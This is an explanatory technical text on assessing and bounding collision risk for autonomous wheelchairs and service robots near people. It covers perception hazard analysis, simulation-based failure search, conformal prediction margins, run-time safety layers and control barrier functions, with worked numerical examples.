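### How can perception go wrong?

"Continue forward" is often the wrong decision because the software misrepresents the corridor. Molloy and McDermid address such errors by adapting HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply words such as "more" and "less" to the flow through a pipe. They apply these words to the flow of information about the scene.

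The analysts describe a scenario, including the place, the machine's goal and what counts as failure. They then choose something that the machine has to perceive and apply ten guidewords to it. For each deviation, they record the hazard, the consequences in that setting, the possible causes and any safety requirement that follows. Six of the guidewords are particularly useful for the child in the doorway:

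| Guideword | What the system reports | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not | No child | The chair drives on at full speed |
| Late | The child, half a second late | The chair hits the child at about 1.1 m/s |
| Intermittent | The child in some images but not others | The software can't estimate the child's speed |
| Other than | A piece of furniture | The planner expects the child to stay still |
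| Reverse | A child walking away, when the child is approaching | The chair brakes too late |
| As well as | A second child who isn't there | The chair makes an unnecessary stop |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" because of failures in real vehicles. In the fatal 2018 Uber collision, the experimental car kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and discarded her previous path each time. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

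Some deviations are physically impossible, such as a negative distance from a forward-facing sensor, and a simple check can reject them. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values, so even checks that seem obvious are worth writing down.

The tables grow quickly, since ten guidewords, five things to perceive and four settings make 200 rows. Molloy and McDermid suggest skipping guidewords that repeat an earlier result, and sharing hazard lists for common functions, as aircraft makers do. A shared list for "pass an open doorway" would mean that wheelchair developers don't each have to start from scratch.

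Their published examples are lane keeping, cruise control and emergency braking in cars. They were also applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building, but they report no results. The method treats each type of sensor separately, and they leave failures that affect several types at once for further study. The method could therefore miss the half-open door that hides the child from both the camera and the lidar.

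### Searching for failures in simulation

The guideword table gives developers a list of errors to try out. In *fault injection*, they deliberately put an error into a working system and observe the result. If they hide the child from the chair's software for a while after the child steps out, the stopping formula predicts the following:

| Child hidden for | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The chair stops 28 cm short |
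| 0.25 seconds | It hits the child at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | It hits the child at 1.1 m/s |
| 1 second | It hits the child at 1.7 m/s without having braked |

Developers can inject faults in simulation, as Piazzoni and colleagues did when they tested a car with gaps in its perception. They can also inject faults into real machines if they protect the user, as Naseri and colleagues did when they gave amputees the wrong knee torque while a harness held them. These experiments show how much harm an error does, but not how often it occurs.

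The doorway has many other variables, such as the child's speed, the angle of the door and the light. With six variables and ten values for each, there are a million combinations. Developers can use a program to search for failures instead of running every combination. The program gives each simulated run a score, such as the smallest clearance between chair and child, and adjusts the variables to make the score worse. If the child stands still, that clearance is the distance at which the child appears minus the chair's stopping distance.

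Without constraints, the program will place the child directly in front of the footrests, where no chair could stop in time. Developers therefore have to restrict it to plausible situations and check whether a better chair could have avoided the collision. Because the program searches for bad cases, the share of its runs that end in a collision can't be used to estimate the accident rate.

To estimate that rate, developers need to know how common each situation is. Suppose a child steps out close to the chair once in 10,000 doorway passes, and the chair hits the child in 1% of those cases, or once in a million passes overall. Developers need around 100 collisions for a reasonably precise estimate (within about 10%), which would take 100 million simulations of ordinary passes. If they simulate only passes in which a child steps out, 10,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. They then divide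 the collision rate in those runs by 10,000 to get the rate for ordinary passes.

This is a simple case of *importance sampling*. In general, developers draw situations x from a distribution g(x) that makes failures common, and correct for it with the real distribution f(x):

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ f(x)/g(x),

where n is the number of runs and the sum covers only those that end in a collision. The method saves a lot of computing, but the answer is only as good as f. On a children's ward, where a child might step out once in 100 passes, the true rate would be 100 times higher. And if g never produces a half-open door, the collisions that such doors cause are missing from the estimate, and nothing in the result gives this away.

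### Simulated people and real ones

Simulated pedestrians are less realistic than simulated brakes. The easiest way to simulate them is to replay recordings of real people, as Taiwo and Ekechi did when they placed simulated robots among recorded pedestrians. Recorded pedestrians move realistically but can't react to the robot. They will walk straight into a wheelchair that a real person would have stepped around, and it will never startle them.

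Other simulators make people react. In the widely used social force model, each person's acceleration is

(v₀ − v)/τ + repulsion,

where v₀ is the velocity they want, v is their current velocity, τ is the time they take to adjust, and the repulsion grows as they get closer to an obstacle. In its basic form, a person in this model always notices the chair and is always able to move away. Suppose simulated people step aside in 95% of close encounters, but patients on a ward manage it in only 50%. The chair will then make contact in 50% of those encounters instead of 5%, and a team that relied on the simulation would underestimate the problem tenfold.

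Real people also interpret what a robot does, which the formula doesn't represent. For instance, they may mistake a stop for hesitation. A child might decide that a hesitating chair is waiting for them, which is the case in the "too late" row of the STPA table.

Tests with dummies and staged obstacles can reveal some hazards before people are exposed to them. Before planning to support patients, the MammoBot team used a 50 kg mannequin fitted with force sensors. These tests confirmed that the robot needed two arms and that each had to carry 8 to 14 kg, depending on the patient.

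Staged tests can also be too easy. How and colleagues' wheelchair passed all of its tests, but at only 0.16 m/s. At that speed, a wheelchair that detects somebody half a second late travels only 8 cm further, compared with 83 cm at 6 km/h, so late detections can easily go unnoticed in a slow test.

### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis is useful only if it changes the design. At 6 km/h, the chair has 28 cm to spare at the doorway. If its detector processes ten images a second and misses the child in two consecutive images, the chair travels another 33 cm and touches the child. At 1 m/s, the chair stops within a metre and has 1.5 metres to spare, so a collision would take 16 consecutive misses.

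If the detector misses the child in 10% of images and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of a long enough run of misses starting when the child appears falls from 9% to about 2%. If that chance is 50%, the probability falls from 5% to about three in a million.

No learned detector can meet a requirement never to miss a child, but engineers can build in and check a speed limit of 1 m/s past open doorways. They still need to measure how long the detector's misses last, because that determines whether the risk left after slowing down is 2% or almost none.

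Developers collect such requirements, and the evidence that the machine meets them, in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Molloy and McDermid note that safety cases are common in many industries and that some standards require them.

For the doorway, the main claim might be that the chair poses an acceptably low risk to people who step into the corridor. It would rest on several narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

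- The chair slows to 1 m/s before every open doorway (driving logs from the building).
- The detector seldom misses a child for long (filmed tests at wheelchair height).
- The brakes achieve 1 m/s² with the heaviest permitted rider (brake tests on the actual floor).
- Commands based on old camera images expire (fault injection).

This layout lets an outsider see where to challenge the argument. If the filmed tests included only adults, the second claim has no support, however good the overall detection rate. The argument also depends on nobody stepping out less than a metre ahead of the chair, and a reviewer can measure in the corridor whether the chair passes the doors closer than that.

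A safety case can still give false confidence. Its writers usually want the machine approved, and a tidy argument may depend on an assumption as strong as Rolland's "no active obstacles". A safety case also goes out of date. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis of a design loses much of its value if the finished machine departs from that design, so the team has to repeat the filmed tests after retraining the detector.

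### What about the situations nobody listed?

Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally guarantee a complete list of what a wheelchair will meet over years of use. Their categories are meant to cover every type of thing, since any object has some shape, but the analysts still have to think of the examples. They could consider the category "moving object" and still miss a ball rolling out of a doorway.

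They also expect the work to become too expensive as robots take on more tasks in more places. They suggest that a dependable robot will eventually have to recognise unfamiliar features and develop its own safety functions for them. That would rely on another learned component, which can be wrong about what is unfamiliar.

Designers can partly address hazards they haven't identified by choosing protections that don't depend on knowing what is there. A chair that slows down at every open doorway is better prepared for a child, a dog or a laundry trolley, even if nobody listed them as hazards. The DFKI chair treats people and objects alike, so it doesn't have to recognise something to avoid it. But it can avoid only what its sensors register, which excludes clean glass and some holes in the floor.

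Developers can also estimate how much is missing from their list. Suppose a team films 2,000 doorway passes, sorts what happened into types, and finds 20 types that occurred exactly once. By a method known as the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next pass will bring something new is about

20/2,000 = 1%.

A chair that passes 100 doorways a day would then encounter something new about once a day at first. Most of these encounters will be harmless. The estimate applies only to the building where the team filmed, but the rate is high enough to be a good reason to keep filming before letting the chair drive unsupervised.

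## Can the error be bounded while the machine is moving?

Developers carry out hazard analysis and simulation before the machine drives. Once it is moving, its planner needs an estimate of how wrong its current predictions might be, because that estimate determines how much room the machine should leave around each person.

Many trajectory predictors supply an estimate of their own error. For each future moment, the network gives a most likely position μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which together describe a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the floor. The region that should contain the person with probability 1 − α is an ellipse, made up of the points x for which

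(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ −2 ln α.

A predictor is *calibrated* if its 99% ellipses contain the person 99% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The usual training objective rewards small ellipses and penalises true positions far from the centre, but it doesn't ensure calibration, and a network can learn to predict ellipses that are much too small or too large.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) compared predictors' stated coverage with their actual coverage on public recordings of pedestrians. On the ETH recording, the 99% region of Social-LSTM, a well-known predictor, contained only about 82% of the true positions, and its 86% region contained about 67%. A planner that relied on the 99% region would therefore be wrong about 18 times in 100 predictions instead of once.

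Replacing the usual training objective with one that penalises both miscalibration and errors in the most likely position usually helped, but the network's confidence still didn't bound the error. For one recent predictor trained this way, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 5.6 percentage points when the training and test data came from the same scenes, and 15.2 points when the test scene was new. With the standard objective, the gaps were 10.9 and 19.6 points.

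To see whether calibration affects driving, they put a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians in 268 scenarios. They tested four predictors in four scenes, training each predictor with and without the method that improves calibration. The method reduced collisions in 10 of the 16 comparisons and increased them in five. In the largest improvement, the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 29% to 15%, but in the Hotel scene the method increased collisions for three of the four predictors.

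### Measuring the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into a region that contains the truth with a stated frequency. It works with any predictor, because it uses only the errors and ignores the network's own confidence. Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, use the simplest form, known as split or inductive conformal prediction. For a wheelchair that predicts where people will be in two seconds, the steps would be:

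1. Collect n predictions for people who were not in the training data, and measure how far each person ended up from the predicted position.
2. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, δ, and take the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that error as the radius of a circle around each new predicted position.

With n = 199 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 1.1 metres, the planner treats everything within 1.1 metres of the predicted position as possibly occupied.

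The proof ranks the new error together with the 199 old ones, from smallest to largest. If every ordering of the 200 errors is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 200. It falls inside the circle if its rank is 190 or lower, which has a probability of 190/200 = 95%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, although a bad one will get a very large circle.

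The assumption that every ordering is equally likely is called *exchangeability*. It fails if engineers collect the errors on a quiet Sunday and the chair then drives through the same corridor during visiting hours. It also fails if most of the errors come from a few people. At ten predictions a second, 199 errors could all come from 20 seconds of one person walking in a straight line, which is weak evidence of how large the errors will be for the next person.

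Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only for *marginal coverage*, which is an average over everyone the chair might meet. Suppose 90% of people in a hospital walk steadily and the circle contains them 98% of the time, while 10% walk with crutches and the circle contains them 68% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, so the guarantee holds even though the circle misses people on crutches nearly a third of the time. Engineers can calibrate for each group separately, but they need enough prediction errors from each group and a detector to tell the groups apart.

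The 95% is also an average over the possible sets of 199 errors. An unlucky set produces a circle that is too small, and it stays too small for as long as the chair uses it. With 199 independent errors, the true coverage is usually between 92% and 98%.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction needs a separate set of recordings, which small pedestrian datasets rarely have enough data to provide, and that adjusting the region afterwards doesn't improve the underlying prediction. Both points are fair. If a predictor is often wrong by 2 metres, conformal prediction will produce regions large enough to cover those errors, leaving the chair no room to move. But their alternative comes with no guarantee, and its results on new scenes show why a guarantee is useful. A developer can use both methods, first training the network for good calibration and then checking it against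 its errors on data it hasn't seen.

### Ten people, ten steps ahead

A planner has to avoid everyone nearby at every moment of its planned path. The simplest way to cover several predictions at once is the union bound, which adds up their probabilities of failure. To keep the total at 5% over ten time steps, each step's prediction may fail only 0.5% of the time. With ten people, there are 100 predictions, and each may fail only 0.05% of the time.

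| Predictions to cover together | Misses allowed for each | Rank needed among 199 errors | Fewest errors that give a finite radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one step | 5% | 190th | 19 |
| One person, ten steps | 0.5% | 199th, the largest | 199 |
| Ten people, ten steps | 0.05% | 200th, which doesn't exist | 1,999 |

In the last row, the formula requires the 200th error, but there are only 199. Only an infinite radius would meet the guarantee, so the chair could never move. With 1,999 errors for each time step, the radius is finite but equals the largest error collected, which may come from somebody who suddenly turned round.

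The union bound makes the radius larger than necessary because errors tend to occur together. If a person unexpectedly turns left, the predictions for all ten steps are wrong. A developer can instead treat each recorded scene as a single example and use its largest error, over all people and steps, as the score. With 199 scenes, the 190th-smallest score then covers all 100 predictions at once, 95% of the time. However, errors are largest for the steps furthest ahead, so those errors also set the radius for the next half-second unless the developer first rescales the errors at each step.

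### Safe settings instead of safe distances

Narteni and colleagues used the same mathematics to try to find navigation program settings that avoid collisions, and to limit how often a setting labelled safe is actually unsafe.

In 10,000 simulations of five minutes each, 20 small robots drove back and forth between opposite corners of a cross and met in the middle. All the robots in a run shared three settings: the safety margin they kept (up to 10 cm), the time within which they had to be able to stop, and the time they took to adjust their speed. A run counted as safe only if there were no collisions.

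The team then trained a classifier to separate safe settings from unsafe ones. Without correction, it labelled 18% of the colliding runs as safe. To reduce this, the team moved the classifier's boundary by a constant ρ, which shrinks the region it labels as safe. They used a separate set of 5,000 calibration runs to choose ρ by two methods, conformal prediction and *probabilistic scaling*. Probabilistic scaling moves the boundary until at most 249 of the 5,000 runs are collisions labelled as safe. That is about 5%, half of the 10% target, and the margin protects against an unlucky set of calibration runs. The chance that such a set makes the guarantee fail is less than one in a million, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

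In the tests, the conformal region wrongly included 10% of colliding runs and the probabilistic one 7%. They included 85% and 84% of the collision-free runs, respectively, so the extra protection excluded few additional collision-free runs. The theorems limit a less strict measure, the share of *all* runs that are both labelled safe and end in a collision, so both regions met the target comfortably.

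The team also extracted simple rules that an engineer could read. One rule predicted no collision if the margin was above 7 cm or the adjustment time was at most a quarter of a second. It wrongly classed 21% of colliding runs as safe, so the simplified rule no longer met the 10% limit. By comparison, a worst-case formula required a margin of 14 to 38 cm for the same robots.

The simulated robots were 8 cm across, moved at up to 0.12 m/s and had perfect perception, so none of the figures apply to a wheelchair. The method could help a developer choose settings before a trial if the simulated people behave like real people. A follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), also looks for settings that avoid deadlocks, in which the robots block each other. It had to include margins of up to half a metre to produce enough deadlocks, because robots with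 margins below 10 cm rarely got stuck.

### Adjusting the margin on the move

A margin fixed in advance can't respond when the crowd changes. Online conformal methods update the radius as errors arrive. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use the rule

new radius = old radius + γ(miss − α),

where α is the target share of misses, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a miss adds 9 cm to the radius and a hit removes 1 cm. The radius therefore settles where there is one miss for every nine hits.

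This gives a guarantee that doesn't need exchangeability. After T updates, all the changes add up to the difference between the last radius and the first. Rearranging gives

share of misses = α + (last radius − first radius)/(γT).

If the radius has grown by a metre after 1,000 updates, the share of misses is 0.1 + 1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 11%, regardless of how the people behaved. Yao and colleagues run three such rules with different values of γ and favour whichever has recently worked best. Over whole simulated runs, the circles contained the person 90% to 92% of the time; the target was 90%.

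But the radius adjusts only after errors occur. Suppose somebody in the corridor breaks into a run and the prediction error jumps from 30 to 75 cm. The radius grows by 9 cm per miss, so it takes five misses to catch up. At four updates a second, that takes 1.25 seconds, during which a wheelchair moving at 6 km/h travels 2.1 metres.

The method is also weakest when a person has just come into view, such as a child stepping out of a doorway. Yao and colleagues show an example in which the circles were too small at first, because the predictor had seen too little of the person's movement and the starting radii of 10 to 50 cm didn't cover its errors. When a person stood still behind their real robot, the circle shrank almost to nothing after about three seconds, which suggests that the robot would be poorly prepared if that person started moving again.

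Yao and colleagues used these circles to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for entering them. In simulations with 20 people in a 12-metre square, the robot collided in 2.9% of runs, compared with 7.3% under a similar policy without uncertainty estimates. It was slower, however, taking 17.5 seconds to reach its goal instead of 12.9. When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, the collision rate rose to 12.8% with uncertainty estimates and 25.8% without them.

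*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses. Predictions of a person's walking speed are often less accurate than predictions of their direction, so the errors are larger along one axis. A circle wide enough to cover the largest errors also blocks space on both sides that the person is unlikely to enter. The method estimates the shape of the ellipse from past prediction errors for each person and adjusts its size online. On average, this reduced the blocked area from 0.89 to 0.35 square metres and raised coverage.

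The table shows coverage at individual moments when fast walkers crossed the robot's path. Coverage is how often the regions contained the person's position one step ahead, and the target was 90%.

| Time step | Circles | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 88% |
| 40 | 52% | 74% |
| 80 | 91% | 90% |

At step 40, the circles missed nearly half of the positions. Their average over the whole run was 77%, which looks much less alarming.

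Li and colleagues cap the size of the regions so that the robot can still find a way through, and they acknowledge that this removes the nominal guarantee. The guarantee is lost because the formula for the share of misses works only if every miss can enlarge the region. With a cap of 1 metre and an error of 1.5 metres, the region will keep missing without growing.

With elliptical regions and a training method that gives more weight to the worst runs, the robot collided in 21% of runs in the crossing crowd, compared with 27% for the policy of Yao and colleagues. In the familiar crowd, the rates were 2.2% and 2.7%. The changes therefore reduced collisions under distribution shift, but the robot still collided almost ten times as often in the crossing crowd as in the familiar one.

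### CoCoNav: plan first, then check

An online method can also make its regions so large that the planner finds no path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating planning from the safety check. The system repeats the same cycle at every step.

The method first predicts each person's next 12 positions from their last eight, using a neural network trained on public pedestrian recordings. It keeps a separate error allowance q for each of the 12 steps. To update an allowance, it compares an old prediction with where people went. It combines the errors for everyone in view into one score, s = √(d₁² + d₂² + …), where d₁ is the first person's error, d₂ is the second's, and so on. No individual error can exceed this score, so an allowance at least as large as s covers everyone. The score is cautious in a crowd. If ten people are each 30 cm from their predicted positions,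 it is 95 cm.

The update has two parts. The first resembles the rule used by Yao and colleagues and raises the allowance slightly after a miss and lowers it slightly after a hit. The second depends on the running total of misses above the target. As this total approaches a limit, the allowance rises steeply, and at the limit it becomes infinite.

The planner then looks for a path that makes progress towards the goal. It treats the allowances as penalties, so it always returns some path, even if that path comes too close to somebody. A separate check decides whether the robot may use it. For every person and each of the 12 steps, the planned clearance from the predicted position must be at least

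d_safe + q + ε,

where d_safe is the clearance the robot has to keep and ε is a small reserve. If d_safe is 0.2 metres, q is 0.5 metres and ε is zero, the path must stay 0.7 metres clear of the predicted position. Then, if the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.5 metres, at least 0.2 metres remain.

If the path fails, the system runs the same check on a small set of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. It picks a good one from those that pass. If none passes, the robot brakes within its acceleration limits and records that it had no certified action. In every case, it carries out only the first command and then repeats the process.

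Guo and colleagues prove the following limit for a run of T steps:

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with B + share of steps with N.

Here δ is the target share of misses. B means the system had no track for somebody who mattered, and N means it could not certify any action. The reasoning is that when everyone is tracked and the action has passed the check, clearance can be too small only if the prediction error exceeded its allowance.

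The term r_T covers the time the method needs to adapt. It shrinks slowly, roughly as πC/(2 ln T), where C is a tuning constant. With C = 0.1, it is 2.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.1 after a million. A smaller C tightens the limit but makes the allowance jump to infinity after fewer excess misses. No path near a tracked person can pass the check with an infinite allowance, so those steps count towards N. The guarantee therefore holds even with a bad predictor, but much of the run may then consist of steps it doesn't cover.

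The limit rises directly with the share of steps in which the system misses at least one relevant person. If δ = 5% and this happens in 5% of steps, the limit doubles to 10%, before adding r_T and N. Having more people nearby can raise it further. If the system independently misses each of two people in 10% of steps, at least one is missing in 19% of steps, and the limit is 24%, again before adding r_T and N. The robot can count the steps with no certified action, but measuring B requires independent cameras, as measuring near misses does.

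The calibration also assumes that the tracked positions are correct, which Guo and colleagues name as a limitation. If the camera consistently places a person half a metre too far away, the predictions can still match the later measurements perfectly, and the allowance will then be close to zero. The single-camera system that Taiwo and Ekechi tested had position errors of about this size.

In simulation, the robot had to cross a 10-metre square with people walking towards it, across its path or in all directions. Guo and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of crowd and number of people:

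| Crowd | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the robot | 10 arrived, 0 collisions | 9 arrived, 0 collisions | 10 arrived, 0 collisions |
| Crossing its path | 10 arrived, 0 collisions | 8 arrived, 0 collisions | 8 arrived, 1 collision |
| Walking in all directions | 10 arrived, 0 collisions | 10 arrived, 1 collision | 8 arrived, 0 collisions |

With eight people walking towards the robot, a competing planner without conformal regions collided in every trial. Another, which treated conformal regions as hard limits, never arrived in time and took 102 seconds on average, compared with CoCoNav's 39. This delay is a form of the freezing robot problem.

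Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The two collisions in all 90 trials give an upper bound of about 7%, if such different crowds can be pooled. The measurements are also noisy. With eight people walking in all directions, CoCoNav collided in 10% of trials in the main comparison and in 20% in a separate test of its components.

In that separate test, the robot's smallest distance from a person averaged 0.52 metres without the safety check and 0.56 metres with it, and the trip time rose from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds. The 4 cm gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Treating the regions almost as hard limits raised the distance to 0.65 metres but lengthened the trip to 46.8 seconds.

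Guo and colleagues also put the system on a four-legged robot with a lidar and a camera. A YOLO network detected people, the perception software ran ten times a second, and the planner ran 50 times a second on a small onboard computer, so the method is fast enough for a real machine. They report neither the number of trials nor a collision rate for the robot, so the safety evidence comes entirely from simulation.

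### From covered steps to safe trips

All of these methods learn from how people moved in the past, but people move differently when the robot drives differently. Suppose engineers calibrate a wheelchair while it drives cautiously and people walk past it without changing course. The errors are small, so the margins shrink and the chair starts to drive closer to people. Now they swerve or stop, and the errors that justified the smaller margins no longer apply. Recalibrating changes the driving again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this circular problem. An online method at least detects the new errors, but only after they have happened.

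Yao and colleagues trained one set of policies among simulated people who avoided the robot and another among people who ignored it. The first set collided in 0.9% of runs when people made way and in 49.5% when they didn't. The second set collided in 0.1% and 2.9% of runs, respectively. Some people in a hospital can't step aside, so these results are a strong argument for training and calibrating with people who don't react, even though this makes the chair slower.

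Average coverage over time also doesn't guarantee coverage in a particular encounter. A program that repeatedly set the radius to infinity for 19 steps and to zero for the next would achieve exactly 95% coverage without using any data about people. Real methods are far better, but the coverage figure alone can't show this. The 52% that Li and colleagues measured came when the crowd was crossing. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for close encounters, people who have just appeared and the groups most likely to be hurt.

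A 5% limit on misses per step can still allow many misses in one trip. At 50 steps a second, a 30-second trip has 1,500 steps, so 75 of them could have too little clearance. Those steps could be scattered harmlessly, but they could also be consecutive, lasting 1.5 seconds, in which a chair at 6 km/h travels 2.5 metres. Using the union bound to limit misses to one trip in 100 would mean allowing each step to fail only 0.0007% of the time, which would take about 150,000 recorded errors for calibration. Calibrating on whole trips is simpler. If engineers record the largest error on each of 199 comparable trips and use the 190th smallest as the radius, 95% of new trips will have no miss. That radius may well be too large for a corridor, and then the chair has to drive more slowly or the hospital has to accept a weaker guarantee.

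Finally, limiting how often the chair comes too close to people does not by itself limit injuries. Suppose that one trip in ten breaks the clearance limit, one in 50 of those trips ends in contact, and one contact in 20 injures somebody. Injuries then happen once in 10,000 trips. Conformal prediction can help limit only the first of these rates. The other two depend on the chair's speed, its padding and who is in the corridor. If half of all contacts caused an injury, as might happen among frail patients, there would be one injury in 1,000 trips, even though the chair broke the clearance limit no more often. The chair can also hurt someone without breaking the limit, for example if it brakes because it has no certified action and an unbelted rider slides out of the seat.

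## Can a simpler safety layer contain a learned controller's mistakes?

A conformal region helps a planner allow for its own errors, but the planner still decides how to drive. With a safety layer, the learned controller only proposes a command. A simpler program, ideally with its own sensors and computer, checks the proposal and can slow or stop the machine. The learned controller can then make quite a few mistakes, as long as the layer catches the dangerous ones. Engineers also call this design run-time assurance. The introductory paper *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites systems that stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

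Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a simple safety layer for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Standard navigation software drives the robot. The safety program's only rule is to send a stop signal when the laser scanner detects something within 5 cm. While the stop signal is on, a relay program between the navigation software and the motors replaces every command with zero speed.

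The team proved that whenever the safety program records the robot as too close to something, it eventually records the robot as stopped. They also proved that a model of the relay always passes on zero speed during a stop signal. Neither proof covers how soon the robot stops, because the checking tool can't express time limits, and neither covers the laser. The published code compares the shortest laser reading with 5 cm, and a laser normally measures from its own position. If the laser sits 20 cm behind the robot's front edge, the robot will hit a wall before the reading falls to 5 cm.

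In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle inside the threshold. In simulation, the layer intervened so often that the team had to adjust the planner's settings. The relay also blocks every command while an obstacle stays within 5 cm, including a command to back away, and the proofs don't cover this drawback.

A wheelchair moving at 6 km/h covers 5 cm in 0.03 seconds and needs about 2.2 metres to stop, so its safety layer has to check further ahead as the chair speeds up.

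### Safety zones on the Bremen wheelchairs

Rolland, the Bremen wheelchair from the 1990s, had a simple safety layer. Lankenau and colleagues designed this layer to stop the chair at the latest possible moment, using a small, detailed map. A separate program used a larger, coarser map to slow the chair as early as possible, which should make hard stops rarer.

*Controlling an Automated Wheelchair via Joystick/Head-Joystick Supported by Smart Driving Assistance* (Röfer, Mandel and Laue, 2009) describes a later version on the Xeno, a powered wheelchair made by Otto Bock. Two laser scanners measure distances 12 cm above the floor. A map 7.5 metres square stores earlier readings, so it still includes obstacles that the chair's wheels and casing now hide from the scanners.

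The *safety zone* is the area of floor that the chair would sweep over while braking. It depends on the chair's speed, turning rate and outline, the commands already sent, the delay before the brakes act, the deceleration and the largest expected measurement errors. It also depends on how the chair steers while braking. When the Xeno receives a full stop command, its motors turn the front castors straight ahead, so the chair leaves the curve it was following, and a zone calculated along that curve would be in the wrong place.

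The team calculated the zones in advance and stored them in a table. The wheel speeds give the direction of motion, φ = atan2(v_right, v_left), which selects a zone. Each floor cell in that zone holds the lowest value of |v_right| + |v_left| at which the braking chair would reach that cell.

With the half-second delay and gentle braking used earlier, a chair moving faster than 1.3 m/s cannot stop before reaching a cell 1.5 metres straight ahead, so that cell holds 2.6 m/s. A chair moving at 1 m/s has a total of 2 m/s, which is below that value, so it can continue even if the cell contains an obstacle. At 6 km/h the total is 3.3 m/s, so the chair has to slow down if the cell is occupied.

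The assistant can also steer. For each cell, the table records which side of an obstacle the chair should pass on, given where the rider points the joystick. If the rider points it straight at the obstacle, the chair slows and stops in front of it, since the rider may want to pull up to a desk. The assistant never drives faster than the rider asks and never switches between forwards and reverse.

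Eight healthy people tried it with an ordinary joystick and with one operated by head movements. They had five collisions in 15 completed runs without assistance and none in 16 runs with it, but assistance made the runs 42% longer with the ordinary joystick and 35% longer with the head joystick. Sixteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about one run in six. A later poster, Röfer, Frese and Krieg-Brückner's *Quantitative Driving Assistance for Everyday Use* (2010), mentions three industrial prototypes and pilot studies that included patients, but gives no collision figures.

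The driving assistant on the current DFKI chair works on the same principle. It looks for a way to steer round an obstacle and stops in time if there is none. The original version checked a flat map. The three-dimensional version checks each of the stacked outlines described earlier against a slice of the scene at the same height.

The separate slices let a rider pull up to a table. The footrests can go under it, while the assistant uses the slice at armrest height to stop the chair before the rider hits the edge. If the software flattened the scene into one map, the table top would block the footrests even though they fit underneath. Mandel and colleagues report that the assistant consistently ran its 50 checks a second on the chair's onboard computer.

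### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A *control barrier function* provides a limit that tightens gradually as the chair approaches an obstacle. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) defines a barrier function as a number whose sign shows whether the system is in the safe region. For a wheelchair, let h be the clearance minus the minimum clearance required. The layer then enforces

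dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. If the chair is heading straight for a stationary obstacle, h shrinks at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 0.5 per second and h = 1 metre, the chair may approach at 0.5 m/s. When h has fallen to 20 cm, the limit is 10 cm/s. As long as the condition holds, h stays at or above h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is its starting value. This gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero.

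A *safety filter* uses this condition to correct commands. As *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the original. In the example above, it would reduce a planner's command of 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s. It would leave a command to back away unchanged. A chair travelling at 60 degrees to the direction of the obstacle approaches it at only half the chair's speed, so the filter would allow 1 m/s.

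The brakes limit the choice of γ. To keep v equal to γh as h shrinks, the chair must slow at a rate of γv. At 6 km/h and γ = 0.5, that is 0.83 m/s², which is within the gentle braking of 1 m/s² used earlier. With γ = 2, it is 3.3 m/s², so a chair that can only brake gently will hit the obstacle even though it was obeying the speed limit when braking began. Filters that control acceleration therefore use *higher-order* barrier functions, which account for the approach speed as well as the distance.

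The calculation also depends on an accurate measurement of the clearance, h. Suppose perception overstates h by 0.59 metres, the typical position error that Taiwo and Ekechi found in one scene. When the chair measures h as 1 metre, the true value is 0.41 metres, so the limit should be about 0.2 m/s. The filter instead allows 0.5 m/s and cannot detect the error from its calculation.

A margin for perception error restores the condition. Let ĥ be the measured value and e the most by which perception can overstate it. The filter enforces

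v ≤ γ(ĥ − e).

Because ĥ − e never exceeds the true h, the chair's speed stays below γh. With e = 0.59 metres, the limit is again 0.2 m/s. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops a general version of this margin and examines how to estimate the worst-case error of a learned perception model from the density of its training data.

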